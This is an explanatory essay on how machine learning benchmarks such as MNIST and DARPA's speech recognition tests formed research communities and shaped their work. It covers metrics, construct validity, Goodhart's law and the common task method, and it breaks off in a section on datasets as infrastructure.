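# How shared benchmarks form research communities and steer their work

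## What makes a dataset a benchmark?

In machine learning, a benchmark is a test that many research groups use to compare their methods. It consists of a dataset, a task to perform on it and a rule for scoring the results. A group that builds a new speech recogniser or image classifier runs it on the benchmarks its field has settled on and publishes the scores. Reviewers, rivals and funders treat those scores as a measure of progress.

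*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the word "benchmark" to land surveying, where a horizontal groove held a level "bench" for the measuring rod and served as a fixed reference point. Computing borrowed the term for purchasing tests. According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021), the Auerbach Corporation's 1962 reports compared computers on standard sample jobs, which spared buyers from weighing each vendor's features one by one. Machine learning researchers later used the same idea to compare methods instead of machines.

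Benchmarks now organise a large part of artificial intelligence research. This raises the questions of how research communities form around a particular test and whether that test then determines what their members work on.

### The parts of a benchmark

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) divide a benchmark into four parts: a learning problem (the task), a dataset with a fixed split, a metric and a public ranking. Their example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 1998. The task is to identify the digit, from 0 to 9, in a small greyscale image. The dataset has 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The metric is accuracy, the share of test images that a program labels correctly, or its complement, the error rate. For the ranking, Yann LeCun, one of the dataset's creators, kept a list on his personal website of the best results from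 different methods.

The training set holds the examples a program learns from, each with its correct answer. The test set holds examples that researchers keep out of training and use only to score the result. The split matters because a program that stored every training image with its answer would get a perfect score on those images and might fail on new ones. Early researchers in pattern recognition often scored programs on their training examples, and the textbook chapter *Datasets* quotes a 1973 warning against "testing on the training data". MNIST's digits came from a US government collection in which Census Bureau employees had written the training digits and high school students the test digits. MNIST's creators mixed the two sources before splitting them, so that a program would not learn one group's handwriting and be tested on another's.

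Benchmarks set almost no rules for training. "Anything goes on the training set", according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*. Models are compared only on the test set.

The score is the average error over the test examples. The metric compares each of the program's answers with the correct one and assigns an error. For digits, the error is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the average is the error rate. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that for this average to be a sound estimate of how the program would do on fresh examples of the same kind, the test examples must be independent of the program, which rules out training on them. They must also be drawn at random from a single population, and there must be enough of them.

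A leaderboard is a public ranking of methods by their benchmark score. On LeCun's MNIST leaderboard in February 1999, the simplest method, a linear classifier, misclassified 12.0% of the 10,000 test images. The best entry, a neural network system called boosted LeNet-4, misclassified 0.7%. That made it the state of the art, meaning the best score anyone had reported on the benchmark. Two other entries had error rates of 0.8%. The difference was about ten images, which could be due to luck in the choice of test images, but a leaderboard ranks entries by score even when the difference is that small. Current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on MNIST, or around 13 errors. The top methods now score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them, which researchers call saturation.

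### Scoring a speech recogniser

A program either names a digit correctly or it doesn't. A transcript of speech can be slightly wrong or badly wrong, so speech researchers need a metric that counts mistakes within a sentence. Speech recognition was also one of the first fields to organise itself around shared tests, under the US defence research agency DARPA. Its standard metric is the word error rate:

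word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

A substitution is a wrong word, a deletion is a missing word, and an insertion is an extra word. The divisor is the number of words in a correct transcript typed by a person. Suppose two systems transcribe a speaker saying these 20 words: "Please tell Doctor Martin that the meeting on Tuesday has moved to the small room on the second floor today."

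| System | Transcript | Errors | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Please tell Doctor Martin that **a** meeting on Tuesday has moved to **a** small room on second floor today | 2 substitutions, 1 deletion | 3/20 = 15% |
| B | Please tell Doctor **Morton** that the meeting on **Thursday** has moved to the small room on the second floor today | 2 substitutions | 2/20 = 10% |

System B ranks first, even though its transcript gets both the doctor and the day wrong and System A's gets both right. The metric gives every word the same weight, so a wrong name counts as much as a wrong "the".

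Speech recognition is usually scored by word error rate, which counts every word equally. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, note general agreement that a word like "Tuesday" should count for more than "of", but add that nobody has found a replacement metric that works for every application. According to *A text-to-text Alignment Algorithm* (2025), gains in speech recognition often come from frequent words that carry little meaning, while the average hides more damaging errors in names and specialist terms.

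Real tests cover many hours of speech, so a program does the scoring. It lines up each transcript with the correct one and finds the smallest number of edits that turns one into the other. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a garbled line from a recorded telephone call, with six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion against 13 spoken words, for an error rate of 76.9%. Because insertions count, a system that adds enough words can score above 100%. Before counting, researchers standardize the text, for instance by treating "I'm" and "I am" as the same or by spelling out "$100". Two laboratories with different rules for this could get different scores from identical transcripts, so the rules are in effect part of the metric. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology distributes a free scoring program, which removes one source of disagreement.

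A lower error rate does not by itself show that one system is better. The usual check splits the test speech into short segments and subtracts System B's errors from System A's in each one. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, the differences over four segments are 2, −1, −1 and 1. System A has made one more error overall, but the average difference is 0.25 and the standard deviation is six times as large. Four segments are far too few to rank the systems, as the test needs more than 50. If the average difference stays small relative to the variation between segments, the ranking may well be due to chance.

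A score is also specific to the dataset it was measured on. In Jurafsky and Martin's summary of leading speech recognition systems from around 2023–24, the word error rate was 1.4% on clean recordings of audiobooks, 5.8% on telephone conversations between strangers, 16.2% on interviews with African American speakers, and 25.5% on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. There is no single accuracy of speech recognition to report. *Datasets* makes the same point about image classification. The claim that the state of the art is 95% is neither true nor false unless it names the test set, because the figure depends so heavily on which images are in the test.

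### From dataset to benchmark

A dataset with all of these parts may still be just a dataset with a scoring script. It becomes a benchmark when researchers adopt it as a common way to compare methods. Raji and colleagues include this condition in their definition, which describes a benchmark as something "picked up by a community of researchers" for that purpose.

In *AI as a Sport*, a history of benchmarking, Orr and Kang (2024) describe how a dataset usually becomes a benchmark. A team with a new model needs something to test it on and picks a dataset that is convenient, available or to its taste. The model succeeds and other researchers cite it. To show that its own model is better, the next team has to report a score on the same dataset, since scores on different datasets aren't comparable. After a few rounds, reviewers expect to see the dataset in every paper, and its citation count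 starts to pass for evidence of its quality. ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs at the centre of computer vision in the 2010s, became a benchmark in a similarly informal way.

Early luck plays a large part in which datasets become benchmarks. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) compares the process to a social media post going viral, with early citations attracting later ones. An established dataset is hard to replace. Orr and Kang observe that researchers who build a harder or better-designed alternative often have to present it alongside the original, which remains the standard.

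The Iris dataset is an old example of how little a dataset's original purpose matters. The botanist Edgar Anderson measured iris flowers to study how species differ, and in 1936 the statistician Ronald Fisher used the measurements to demonstrate a technique for telling groups apart. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, began sharing a collection of datasets, and Iris became the most popular one in it. Pat Langley, a machine learning researcher at the time, recalled that others adopted the collection because it was easy to use and let them compare their results with earlier findings. Tens of thousands of researchers have since used Iris, and according to *Datasets*, most of them have no interest in irises.

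Many datasets proposed as benchmarks have few recorded results. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing, taken from Papers With Code, a website that gathered published results. Only 1,935, or 51%, had results from at least three points in time. The most popular 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as all other language datasets combined, and the same was true of the most popular 5% of vision datasets. The website missed some papers, so some of the neglected benchmarks were probably used more than these counts suggest.

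A field can also grow quickly without settling on a common test. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (Corley, Lehmann et al., 2026) audits 152 papers on models that learn from satellite imagery for jobs such as mapping crops or floods. The papers used 401 different benchmarks. The three most popular accounted for 10.6% of all evaluations, and 35% of the papers used none of the ten most popular. Corley and colleagues argue that the papers share too few benchmarks for anyone to rank the models from the published record.

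Their audit also found inconsistent scores among papers that did share a dataset. Two of them tested the same model, CROMA, on the same images of cashew plantations and reported scores of 30.1 and 62.2 on a 100-point measure of how well the predicted areas overlap the true ones. Neither gave enough detail to tell whether their set-ups matched. This was an extreme case. Across 252 combinations of model, test and procedure reported by more than one paper, the typical disagreement was 0.1 points, but in 47 it was five points or more. So a community has to agree on the scoring procedure as well as the data, including details that a paper may not mention.

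### Construct validity and Goodhart's law

A leaderboard ranks programs on a dataset, but people usually want to know about an ability, such as whether a program can read, reason or diagnose. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability its users say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers cannot measure intelligence directly as they can height. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two criteria from a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl to AI. Different tests of the same ability, such as several sets of mathematics problems, should give scores that rise and fall together. This shared pattern should also be specific enough to distinguish that ability from others.

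Eriksson and colleagues recount a medical example of failure, in which Oakden-Rayner and others studied a program that detected collapsed lungs in X-ray images with high accuracy. Most of the images of collapsed lungs also showed a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, and the program had learned to spot the tube. When the researchers removed the images with drains, performance fell by more than 20%. The original score correctly measured performance on the full set of images, but it was a poor measure of diagnosis, which matters most for patients who haven't been treated yet.

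Construct validity is a matter of degree, and it depends on how much someone wants to conclude from a score. Freiesleben and Zezulka separate these conclusions into steps. Suppose a system has a 5.8% word error rate on a set of telephone calls. Expecting about 5.8% on new calls of the same kind requires only that the test set meet the statistical conditions. Expecting a similar rate on other collections of conversation requires evidence that scores carry over between datasets. Concluding that the system is good at speech recognition in general also requires an argument that the calls and the word error rate represent what people mean by "good at speech recognition". Papers often jump straight to the last step. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on tests for language models, lists misdirected research among the consequences of poor construct validity.

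Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. Suppose a company ties its speech team's bonuses to the word error rate. Short, common words make up much of any conversation, so the quickest gains come from words like "the" and "of". The team spends a year on them and the rate falls from 10% to 8%, but the system still transcribes names as badly as before. A drop in the rate is now weaker evidence of a more useful transcriber than it was before the bonus, when nobody had a reason to favour one kind of word over another.

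Goodhart's law is different from a flaw in the data. The X-ray program learned the wrong thing because its images were flawed from the beginning, even without anyone trying to raise a score. Goodhart's law applies when people are under pressure to raise one. A dataset's uptake creates that pressure, because researchers who must report a score on it have a reason to choose work that will raise that score.

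## How did shared tests become a way to organise research?

Researchers in the late 1950s felt no such pressure, because no dataset had spread beyond the laboratory that made it. Several American laboratories were writing programs to read handwritten letters and numbers, but each scored its program on its own characters, so nobody could tell whose method was better.

### Highleyman's characters

Highleyman and Kamentsky, two researchers at Bell Labs, built a scanner that turned handwriting into punched cards for a computer to read. They asked 50 people to write out the 26 letters and ten digits, which gave them 1,800 characters. Highleyman later used these to compare methods that other teams had proposed, and laboratories around the country asked for copies. In 1963 he offered to mail the data to anyone who would pay for copying and postage. Orr and Kang quote him describing it as an "unintended,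 incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard". He thought a proper standard would need more planning and a more complete set of characters.

Even so, a large discrepancy soon appeared. Bledsoe and Browning had reported that their method recognised 78.4% of hand-printed characters, but when Highleyman and Kamentsky reproduced it and ran it on their own data, it recognised 19.6%. Random guessing among 36 characters would score 2.8%, so the method still worked to some extent. The two scores came from different handwriting, and a program that suits one set of writers may do badly on another, so the gap doesn't mean that Bledsoe and Browning had misreported their result. Researchers went on arguing about particular methods, but they could now base their arguments on the same characters.

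Bledsoe then repeated the experiment on Highleyman's data himself. He trained his program on the characters of 40 writers and tested it on those of the other ten. Orr and Kang think this was probably the first documented split between training and test data. Splitting by writer made the test stricter than setting aside a random fifth of the characters would have, because the program had not trained on any of the handwriting in the test.

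All of this was informal. No neutral party checked anyone's score, and a laboratory that had the cards had the test characters too.

### Pierce's criticism and the funding gap

In machine translation and speech recognition, the problem was instead that funders stopped believing researchers. John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive, chaired a committee on machine translation, known as ALPAC, that reported to the US National Academy of Sciences in 1966. It found that people took longer to read machine translations than human ones and understood less, and that the country had enough human translators. It recommended that the government support linguistics as a science and spend its translation money "hardheadedly toward important, realistic, and relatively short-range goals".

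Liberman (2015), in *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works*, says that funders drew an unstated message from the report and that American funding for machine translation fell to zero for more than 20 years. Cieri, Liberman and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing*, quote a milder judgement, that the report virtually ended the research for more than a decade.

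Pierce was blunter about speech recognition. In a 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* he compared its appeal for funders to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamor," he wrote. He also complained that the typical researcher builds an elaborate system that "either does very little or flops in an obscure way", and that nobody gains any "simple, clear, sure knowledge" from it. If Pierce was right, funders could not tell a promising system from a showy one, and researchers learned little from each other's failures.

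DARPA paid for one more attempt, a speech understanding programme that ran from 1972 to the mid-1970s. One of its systems, HWIM, answered spoken questions about a travel budget and understood about half of its test sentences. Another, Hearsay-II, interpreted 90% of its sentences correctly, but it worked on a different task with different sentences, so these figures can't be used to rank the two systems. DARPA ended the funding and, according to Cieri and colleagues, paid for no more speech research for about ten years.

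### The common task method

By the mid-1980s many American research managers shared Pierce's doubts, but many people also thought that the country needed speech technology and that it was possible in principle. Liberman, like Orr and Kang, credits Charles Wayne, who was on loan to DARPA from the National Security Agency, with finding a way out of this impasse. Some sources name Allen Sears instead. DARPA's *Speech Recognition* (1987), the proceedings of a workshop held that March, names Commander Sears as manager of the speech programme at the time of its first tests, which establishes who was in charge in 1987 but not who had proposed the scheme two years earlier.

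In Liberman's account, the scheme answered each of Pierce's criticisms. A neutral agency would score every system with a fixed metric on shared data, so that a good demonstration could no longer be mistaken for a good system. Participants would also have to reveal their methods to DARPA and to each other when the scores came out, so that everyone learned from each attempt. This approach, in which many groups work on the same task and data and a neutral party regularly scores them, became known as the common task method or common task framework.

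The first task was to transcribe spoken requests to a navy database, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. BBN, a research company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, wrote the sentences after long discussions with navy researchers, and Texas Instruments recorded people reading them aloud.

1. The organisers negotiate the task and the test procedure with the researchers, and publish both before the work starts. Pallett (1987), in *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*, describes how this went for speech. Pallett worked at the National Bureau of Standards, which was renamed NIST in 1988. He circulated a marked-up draft in June 1986, discussed it with five companies and universities that summer, and brought a revised outline to a meeting of the whole programme in the autumn.
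2. The standards agency writes the scoring software and hands it out, so that any laboratory can compute its own score exactly as the agency would.
3. The agency publishes training data and a development test set, which researchers can use as often as they like while they build their systems.
4. It withholds a further set of test data and releases some of it for each formal evaluation.
5. The laboratories run their systems on the new data and report the results, and the agency checks them.
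6. At a workshop, each laboratory describes what it changed and how much the change helped. The participants can also criticise the task and the metric, and the organisers revise the plan for the next round.

According to Cieri and colleagues, the cycle then repeats until the programme meets its goals or spends its money.

### What the first speech tests measured

In the usual account of the first tests, a statistical system from BBN beat a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon University. The two approaches did differ greatly. Carnegie Mellon's system turned the sound into possible phonetic labels and matched these against a dictionary of pronunciations, which its builders had expanded with more than 150 rules about how people speak. One rule allowed for speakers who run the last two syllables of "Columbia" together.

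BBN's system, BYBLOS, used hidden Markov models, which represent each speech sound as a chain of states with probabilities that the program estimates from recordings. The recordings needed only a list of the words spoken, not phonetic labels. To recognise a sentence, BYBLOS searched for the most probable sequence of words given the sound. *Combining Multiple Knowledge Sources for Continuous Speech Recognition* (Schwartz, Barry and colleagues, 1989), BBN's final report to DARPA, describes a 1985 trial on a small vocabulary of email commands. BYBLOS got 76% of the words right with one model for each sound, and 90% when it also modelled how a sound changes with its neighbours.

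The original test documents don't record a direct contest between the two systems in 1987, however. *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* (Pallett, 1988) records that in March 1987 BBN reported its results on 100 sentences from four speakers, after training on those speakers' voices. About a month later Carnegie Mellon reported results for its system, ANGEL, on a different 100 sentences from ten other speakers. ANGEL was meant to work for any speaker, which is harder. The laboratories could also use their own scoring software, and they wrote some words differently. BBN's output had "San Diego" as two words where the official word list had one, and Carnegie Mellon's could contain "CITRUS-1", apparently for an alternative pronunciation of "citrus". DARPA's proceedings refer to a March "dress rehearsal".

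The organisers fixed these problems over the next 15 months.

| Test | Sentences for systems trained on the speaker | Sentences for systems meant for any speaker | Scoring software |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1987 | 100, from 4 speakers | 100, from 10 different speakers | Each laboratory's own |
| October 1987 | 200, from 8 speakers | 160, from 10 speakers | Standard program from the Bureau |
| June 1988 | 300, from 12 speakers | The same 300 | Standard program, slightly revised |

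The June 1988 test was the only one in the series that used the same sentences for both kinds of system, according to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *June 1988 Benchmark Tests*.

Small details of the set-up greatly affected the scores. The most important was the grammar, the set of word sequences that a system would consider. Speech researchers describe how restrictive a grammar is by its perplexity, roughly the number of words that could come next at any point. With no grammar, the navy task had a perplexity of 1,000, because any word in the vocabulary could follow any other. BBN supplied one grammar that allowed only word pairs found in its sentence patterns, with a perplexity of 60, and another that allowed only the patterns themselves, with a perplexity of 10.

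Pallett gives 96% of words correct as typical of the best results in October 1987. That figure ignores extra words inserted by the system. The word error rate, which counts substitutions (2.5%), insertions (2.5%) and deletions (1.5%), was 6.5%. In the worst results, from runs without a grammar, about 20% of words were correct and the word error rate was more than 150%. Kubala, Chow and colleagues (1988), in *Continuous speech recognition results of the BYBLOS system*, reported BBN's best result, a word error rate of 1.4% over eight speakers. It used the tightest grammar, the pattern grammar, which Schwartz and colleagues later described as unrealistically constrained.

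The standard scoring program also had a flaw. It looks for the alignment with the fewest errors, so when a system gets most words wrong, the program pairs wrong words with correct ones and counts substitutions where the system had dropped one word and added another. Melvyn Hunt, a speech researcher in Ottawa, measured the effect by simulation. The program's estimates were almost exact for a good system, but for a very bad one it reported a deletion rate of 0.16% when the true rate was 26.9%. The organisers knew about this but kept the program because the alternative was to mark the start and end of every word by hand. The bias mattered least for the accurate systems that the research programme was trying to produce.

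The Bureau scored the systems neutrally, but BBN, one of the competitors, had designed much of the test. BBN had written the test sentences, and both it and Carnegie Mellon had access to the full list, so in some cases the laboratories had adapted their grammars to a list that included the test sentences. Laboratories weren't supposed to tune their systems on the test recordings, but they could reuse the recordings to compare grammars or algorithms. Pallett acknowledged that heavy reuse of this kind amounts to training on the test material. For later rounds the Bureau held back a separate store of recordings, some of which was still unreleased after the October 1989 test.

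Carnegie Mellon's next choice of system is better evidence for the statistical approach than the 1987 scores. In April 1988 the university reported results for Sphinx, a new system that also relied on hidden Markov models and was designed to work for any speaker. Sphinx was also its entry in October 1989, according to the Linguistic Data Consortium. By then BBN could claim that BYBLOS had the highest accuracy so far on the government's 1,000-word test.

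Sphinx also benefited from the rule that participants had to share their methods. Most speech systems listed several pronunciations for each word because people say words differently, and some in the programme listed ten or more. BBN tried about two per word and was surprised to find that one worked better. Its system, BYBLOS, already modelled how sounds vary with their neighbours, and every extra pronunciation made a word easier to confuse with others. Schwartz and colleagues say Sphinx improved dramatically when Carnegie Mellon removed the alternatives at BBN's suggestion. The claim comes from BBN's own report to its funder, but it describes the kind of exchange that Pierce had found missing in 1969.

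### Why researchers accepted it

Many people disliked the scheme at first. Liberman recalls sceptics who sided with Pierce and said that you can't turn water into gasoline, whatever you measure. Researchers complained that the scheme was like being back in first grade, where you are told exactly what to do and then tested over and over.

Liberman gives three reasons why it worked anyway, the obvious one being money. DARPA could justify starting the programme because a neutral score protected it against exaggerated claims, and continuing it because the scores showed progress from year to year. Orr and Kang add that scores let officials follow the work without relying on the engineers' own reports. Koch and Peterson (2024), whose history *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* also blames benchmarks for later narrowing the field, treat this as a change in how AI researchers judged their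 work. Before the 1980s they had relied on peer review and debate between rival schools, which are slow and weigh many qualities at once, whereas a benchmark measures one quality and gives a result immediately.

The second reason is that the scoring was automatic and the software was public. A laboratory could make a small change to its system, run the test, keep the change if the score improved and start again. Researchers call this hill-climbing. According to Liberman, people who had objected to a test twice a year were soon testing themselves every hour. Shared tests also favoured statistical methods, because systems that must all interpret the same ambiguous recordings succeed by guessing well on average. Statistical methods need large amounts of training data, so researchers had more reason to share data, which made the methods better.

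Liberman's third reason is that the tests created a community whose members compared results on the same data and picked up each other's techniques. Taking part became valuable enough that some laboratories joined without funding. In an abstract for a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011), he wrote that the scheme began as an attempt to guard against fraud and turned out to be "an extraordinarily effective way to foster technical communication".

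Liberman belongs to the Linguistic Data Consortium, which grew out of the programme, so he is not a detached observer. He also attributes progress in language technology over the same decades to the growth of digital text and to better machine learning with more computing power. He thinks the change in research culture probably mattered more than either, but all three happened together, and his comparison of before and after can't separate their effects. There is stronger evidence that the tests changed how researchers worked.

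### The spread beyond speech

In 1992 DARPA and NIST began the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual workshop where research groups compare their methods for finding relevant documents in a shared collection. It was still running in 2015, when Liberman listed it and an offshoot for searching video among dozens of current examples of this way of organising research.

Access to data was the main obstacle to spreading the method. Speech and text collections were expensive, and those that existed were either private or available on inconsistent terms. Liberman and a colleague warned in 1993 that university researchers and smaller companies risked "being frozen out of the process almost entirely". To widen access, DARPA had already funded the Linguistic Data Consortium, founded at the University of Pennsylvania in 1992. Its members pay an annual fee and keep the datasets released that year.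 DARPA's initial grant required the consortium to become self-supporting. Thirty years later, its catalogue had more than 900 datasets in 107 languages and dialects.

Liberman illustrates the change with two conferences. In 1983, none of the 34 presentations at the first Conference on Applied Natural Language Processing used a published dataset or a formal metric. In 2010, all 274 presentations at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics used published data and evaluation methods, apart from a few that introduced new datasets or metrics. The conferences had different audiences, which may account for some of the contrast but not for a shift from none to nearly all. By 2010, researchers had applied the method to machine translation, image analysis and many other problems. Companies had adopted the format too, most famously for the Netflix Prize, a film recommendation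 contest that opened in 2006.

From this experience Liberman draws a general rule, that the error rate on a shared task falls by a fixed percentage each year until it nears a floor that depends on the task and the quality of the data. His example of rapid progress is a set of house numbers cut from Google Street View photographs, with 26,032 digits in the test set. The error rate on it went from 36.7% in 2011 to 1.92% in 2015. If the error shrinks by the same factor *r* every year, then after four years

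36.7 × *r*⁴ = 1.92

so *r*⁴ is about 0.052 and *r* is about 0.48. The error rate roughly halves each year, passing through 17.6%, 8.4% and 4.0% on the way.

This calculation assumes a fixed rate without testing it. One large drop followed by three slow years would give the same average. The result also depends heavily on the starting point. If a stronger method had already brought the error rate down to 10% in 2011, the yearly fall would be 34%.

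Liberman also says that progress usually comes from many small steps, and that a 1% improvement is worth celebrating. If each step removes 1% of the remaining errors, halving the error rate takes 69 steps. One laboratory would struggle to find 69 improvements in a year, but a few dozen laboratories that publish their methods might.

Progress isn't always steady either. In Liberman's own example, speech recognition, word error rates on recorded telephone conversations had stalled at 20–30% around 2000, although researchers had shared data and a common metric. Error rates on such conversations have since fallen below 6%, so anyone applying the rule then could have wrongly concluded that the task had reached a floor.

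## How does a research community form around one dataset?

In the 1980s DARPA paid laboratories to work on the same recordings. Most benchmarks have no such sponsor, but researchers still gather around them. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Papers With Code counted more than 15,000 papers with results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. People who work on the same benchmarked task and compare results form a task community, even if most of them never meet.

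Researchers usually start using a dataset because it saves them work. They keep using it because, after a few years, giving it up would cause them more trouble than its faults do.

### Cheap entry and comparable results

Collecting and labelling data takes money, people and time, so researchers reuse existing datasets. Orr and Kang mention a dataset built to test shopping recommendations. Other researchers now commonly use it to test programs that judge whether a written review is favourable. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, describe an abundance of shared language data and free software for working with it. A graduate student can often download a standard benchmark, run a published program on it and start changing that program without collecting any data.

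A shared dataset also makes the student's results meaningful to researchers elsewhere. When Highleyman offered his handwritten characters to other laboratories in 1963, he complained that published work often left the quality or source of its data unclear. Orr and Kang explain what his offer changed using the idea of "virtual witnessing", from Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer, two historians of early experimental science. The term describes how people who could not attend an experiment relied on a detailed written account of it, including the experimenter's mistakes. With a shared dataset, readers can also run the method themselves on the same examples. In Orr and Kang's view, pattern recognition researchers could now work separately and legitimately compare their results for the first time.

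### Deadlines and credit

Meetings help turn the users of a shared dataset into a community. In *Language resources, intelligence, and community*, Liberman (2018) gives three reasons to build collections of language data: to document languages, to train machine learning systems and to create research communities. He thinks the last is the least obvious, and that a community needs suitable tasks and metrics as well as data. The DARPA evaluations also gave participants a shared deadline.

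Many conferences now run shared tasks on a similar calendar. Church and Hestness list several, including TREC for search and WMT for machine translation. Researchers can keep using a task's data as a test long after its deadline. Liberman illustrates this with two works by the computer scientist Fernando Pereira. In his 1982 doctoral thesis, Pereira used formal logic to answer database queries written in English, and he had no common task to refer to. In 2016, he and colleagues at Google published a method for matching names in a text to the right database entries. They reported that it beat the best earlier systems on the shared tasks CoNLL 2003 and TAC KBP 2010, 2011 and 2012. The oldest of these contests had taken place 13 years earlier.

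A good score also earns researchers credit, because a reviewer who doesn't follow a paper's mathematics can still see that its method beats last year's best. Church and Hestness recall that by the early 2000s it was unusual to see a language processing paper without an evaluation section. They worry that journals and conferences are coming to judge papers almost entirely by their scores and no longer expect insight into why a method works.

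There is less evidence that good scores also bring jobs and grants. The European Commission's *AI research* (2021) warns that careers and project funding may depend more on good results as a benchmark gains influence. This is plausible, but the Commission gives no figures on hiring or grants.

### The cost of leaving

A laboratory that wants to compare a new image classifier with ten published rivals can run its own classifier on the established benchmark and copy the other ten scores from published papers. If it chooses a better dataset that nobody else has used, it has to run all eleven classifiers, including ten it didn't write, and reviewers may suspect that it set up the rivals carelessly. The next laboratory will probably still report on the old dataset, so few people will have a reason to cite the new scores.

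Each laboratory would lose little by switching benchmarks if the whole community switched at once, but no single laboratory can arrange that. A benchmark can therefore keep its users long after most of them have noticed its faults. Orr and Kang quote the sociologists Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, who wrote that standards have "significant inertia" and can be very expensive to change. This may partly explain why task communities concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets between 2015 and 2020, as Koch, Denton and colleagues found in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*.

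### A workshop that became EMNLP

One well-documented research community in language processing grew from a single meeting. Its members came together around large collections of text in general, not one benchmark, so it is a better example of how regular meetings and credit for work help form a community than of how a particular test attracts researchers.

The call for papers for the *Workshop on Very Large Corpora* (Yarowsky, 1993) went out to researchers by email in January 1993. A corpus is a collection of text for studying language, and "very large" meant anything from about 10,000 words to a billion. Papers were due on 1 April, and the workshop was on 22 June at Ohio State University, just before the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main society. The organisers wanted to bring together companies whose products drew on tens of billions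 of words and academics who worked with far fewer, hoping that the companies would push the academics to use more data and the academics would push the companies to attempt more ambitious analysis.

Kenneth Church, then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, chaired the programme of the first SIGDAT meeting. Six years later, in *What's Happened Since the First SIGDAT Meeting?*, he wrote that the organisers would have called it a conference if anyone could have predicted so large a turnout. He thought the most immediate cause of the turnout was the sudden abundance of text. Ten years earlier, a collection of one million words was considered large.

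In *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*, Church (2007; printed in 2011) recalls that the field had spent years on problems that were too hard for it, and that funding was scarce. He and his colleagues argued for simpler tasks that they could solve with the new data, such as labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or something else. They founded a group within the ACL called SIGDAT to give this work a forum, and at the time they wanted only "a seat at the table". Their workshop grew into the conferences on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP). At first these differed from the main ACL conference in size, topic and location, but the differences largely disappeared over the years.

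Church came to think that they had been too successful. They had made room for their own kind of work, "but now there is no longer much room for anything else". One neglected problem was agreement between distant words. In the sentence "The man who said that the trains were late is arriving today", "is" has to agree with "man", eight words earlier, but the statistical models of the time predicted each word from only the previous three or four. The linguist Noam Chomsky had raised this objection in the 1950s. According to Church, engineers who tried to handle such sentences fixed a few rare cases and broke more of the common ones. That lowers the average score, so a community that judges work by averages has little reason to pursue the problem.

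Church feared that students would never hear these objections, because popular textbooks no longer mentioned critics like Pierce. He also suggested that the field swings between data and theory every couple of decades and might swing back to theory in the 2010s, though he admitted that he drew the swings to make a point. Instead, neural networks, which also learn from data, took over. They now cope well with sentences like the one about the trains, so learning from data eventually solved much of a real problem that the field had neglected.

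The move towards data began before the 1993 workshop. Church cites an analysis by Hall and others of 16,500 papers, which dates the shift to 1988. By 1993 researchers already had the text, and funders wanted results they could count. The workshop and its successors gave these researchers a place to publish and a deadline. We can't tell from Church's account how much of the later growth would have happened without them.

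### Which groups set the records

Church described one community from the inside, while *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues, 2021) compared many. The study linked around 2,000 results on 25 popular benchmarks from Papers With Code to the papers that reported them. The benchmarks included CIFAR-100, a harder relative of CIFAR-10, and SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a text.

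One study identified communities from links between researchers and institutions, including links other than co-authorship, so two people who have never written a paper together can belong to the same community. These communities are narrower than task communities, because several of them may compete on one benchmark.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues found that the communities most likely to improve a benchmark's best score included both universities and companies, spanned several institutions and kept working on the benchmark. The European Commission, whose Joint Research Centre published the study with three universities, adds that communities with a large technology company such as Google or Microsoft were more likely to succeed.

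Persistence and collaboration may produce better methods, but the pattern has other explanations. If every entry has a 5% chance of setting a record, a group that enters ten times has a 40% chance of setting at least one, even if it is no better at the task than a group that enters once. Success may also cause persistence, since a group that has just set a record has a good reason to stay. And large companies bring computing power, which could explain their advantage even if collaboration itself doesn't help.

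As Martínez-Plumed and colleagues warn, the result also doesn't extend beyond the popular benchmarks they selected. Datasets that failed to attract a community could not have been included, so the study can't show why some datasets succeed and others don't. It is still good evidence that the people at the top of a leaderboard are often a lasting group rather than a series of unconnected newcomers.

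### Infrastructure and fruit flies

Sociologists and historians have compared shared datasets to several other things, and the comparisons lead to different expectations about how a community will behave.

*Bringing the People Back In* (Denton, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) treats datasets as infrastructure, meaning the physical or conceptual tools on which other work depends. People stop noticing infrastructure when it works well. If datasets are like this, researchers will gradually stop asking who collected the examples, whom they represent and which choices went into the labels. Denton and colleagues see signs of this in machine learning textbooks, many of which cover data briefly or not at all. They also expect the effect to reach commercial products, because researchers move between universities and companies and take their habits with them. Companies have much more data than academics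 do, but Denton and colleagues think researchers tend to see this as a difference in scale and rarely in kind.

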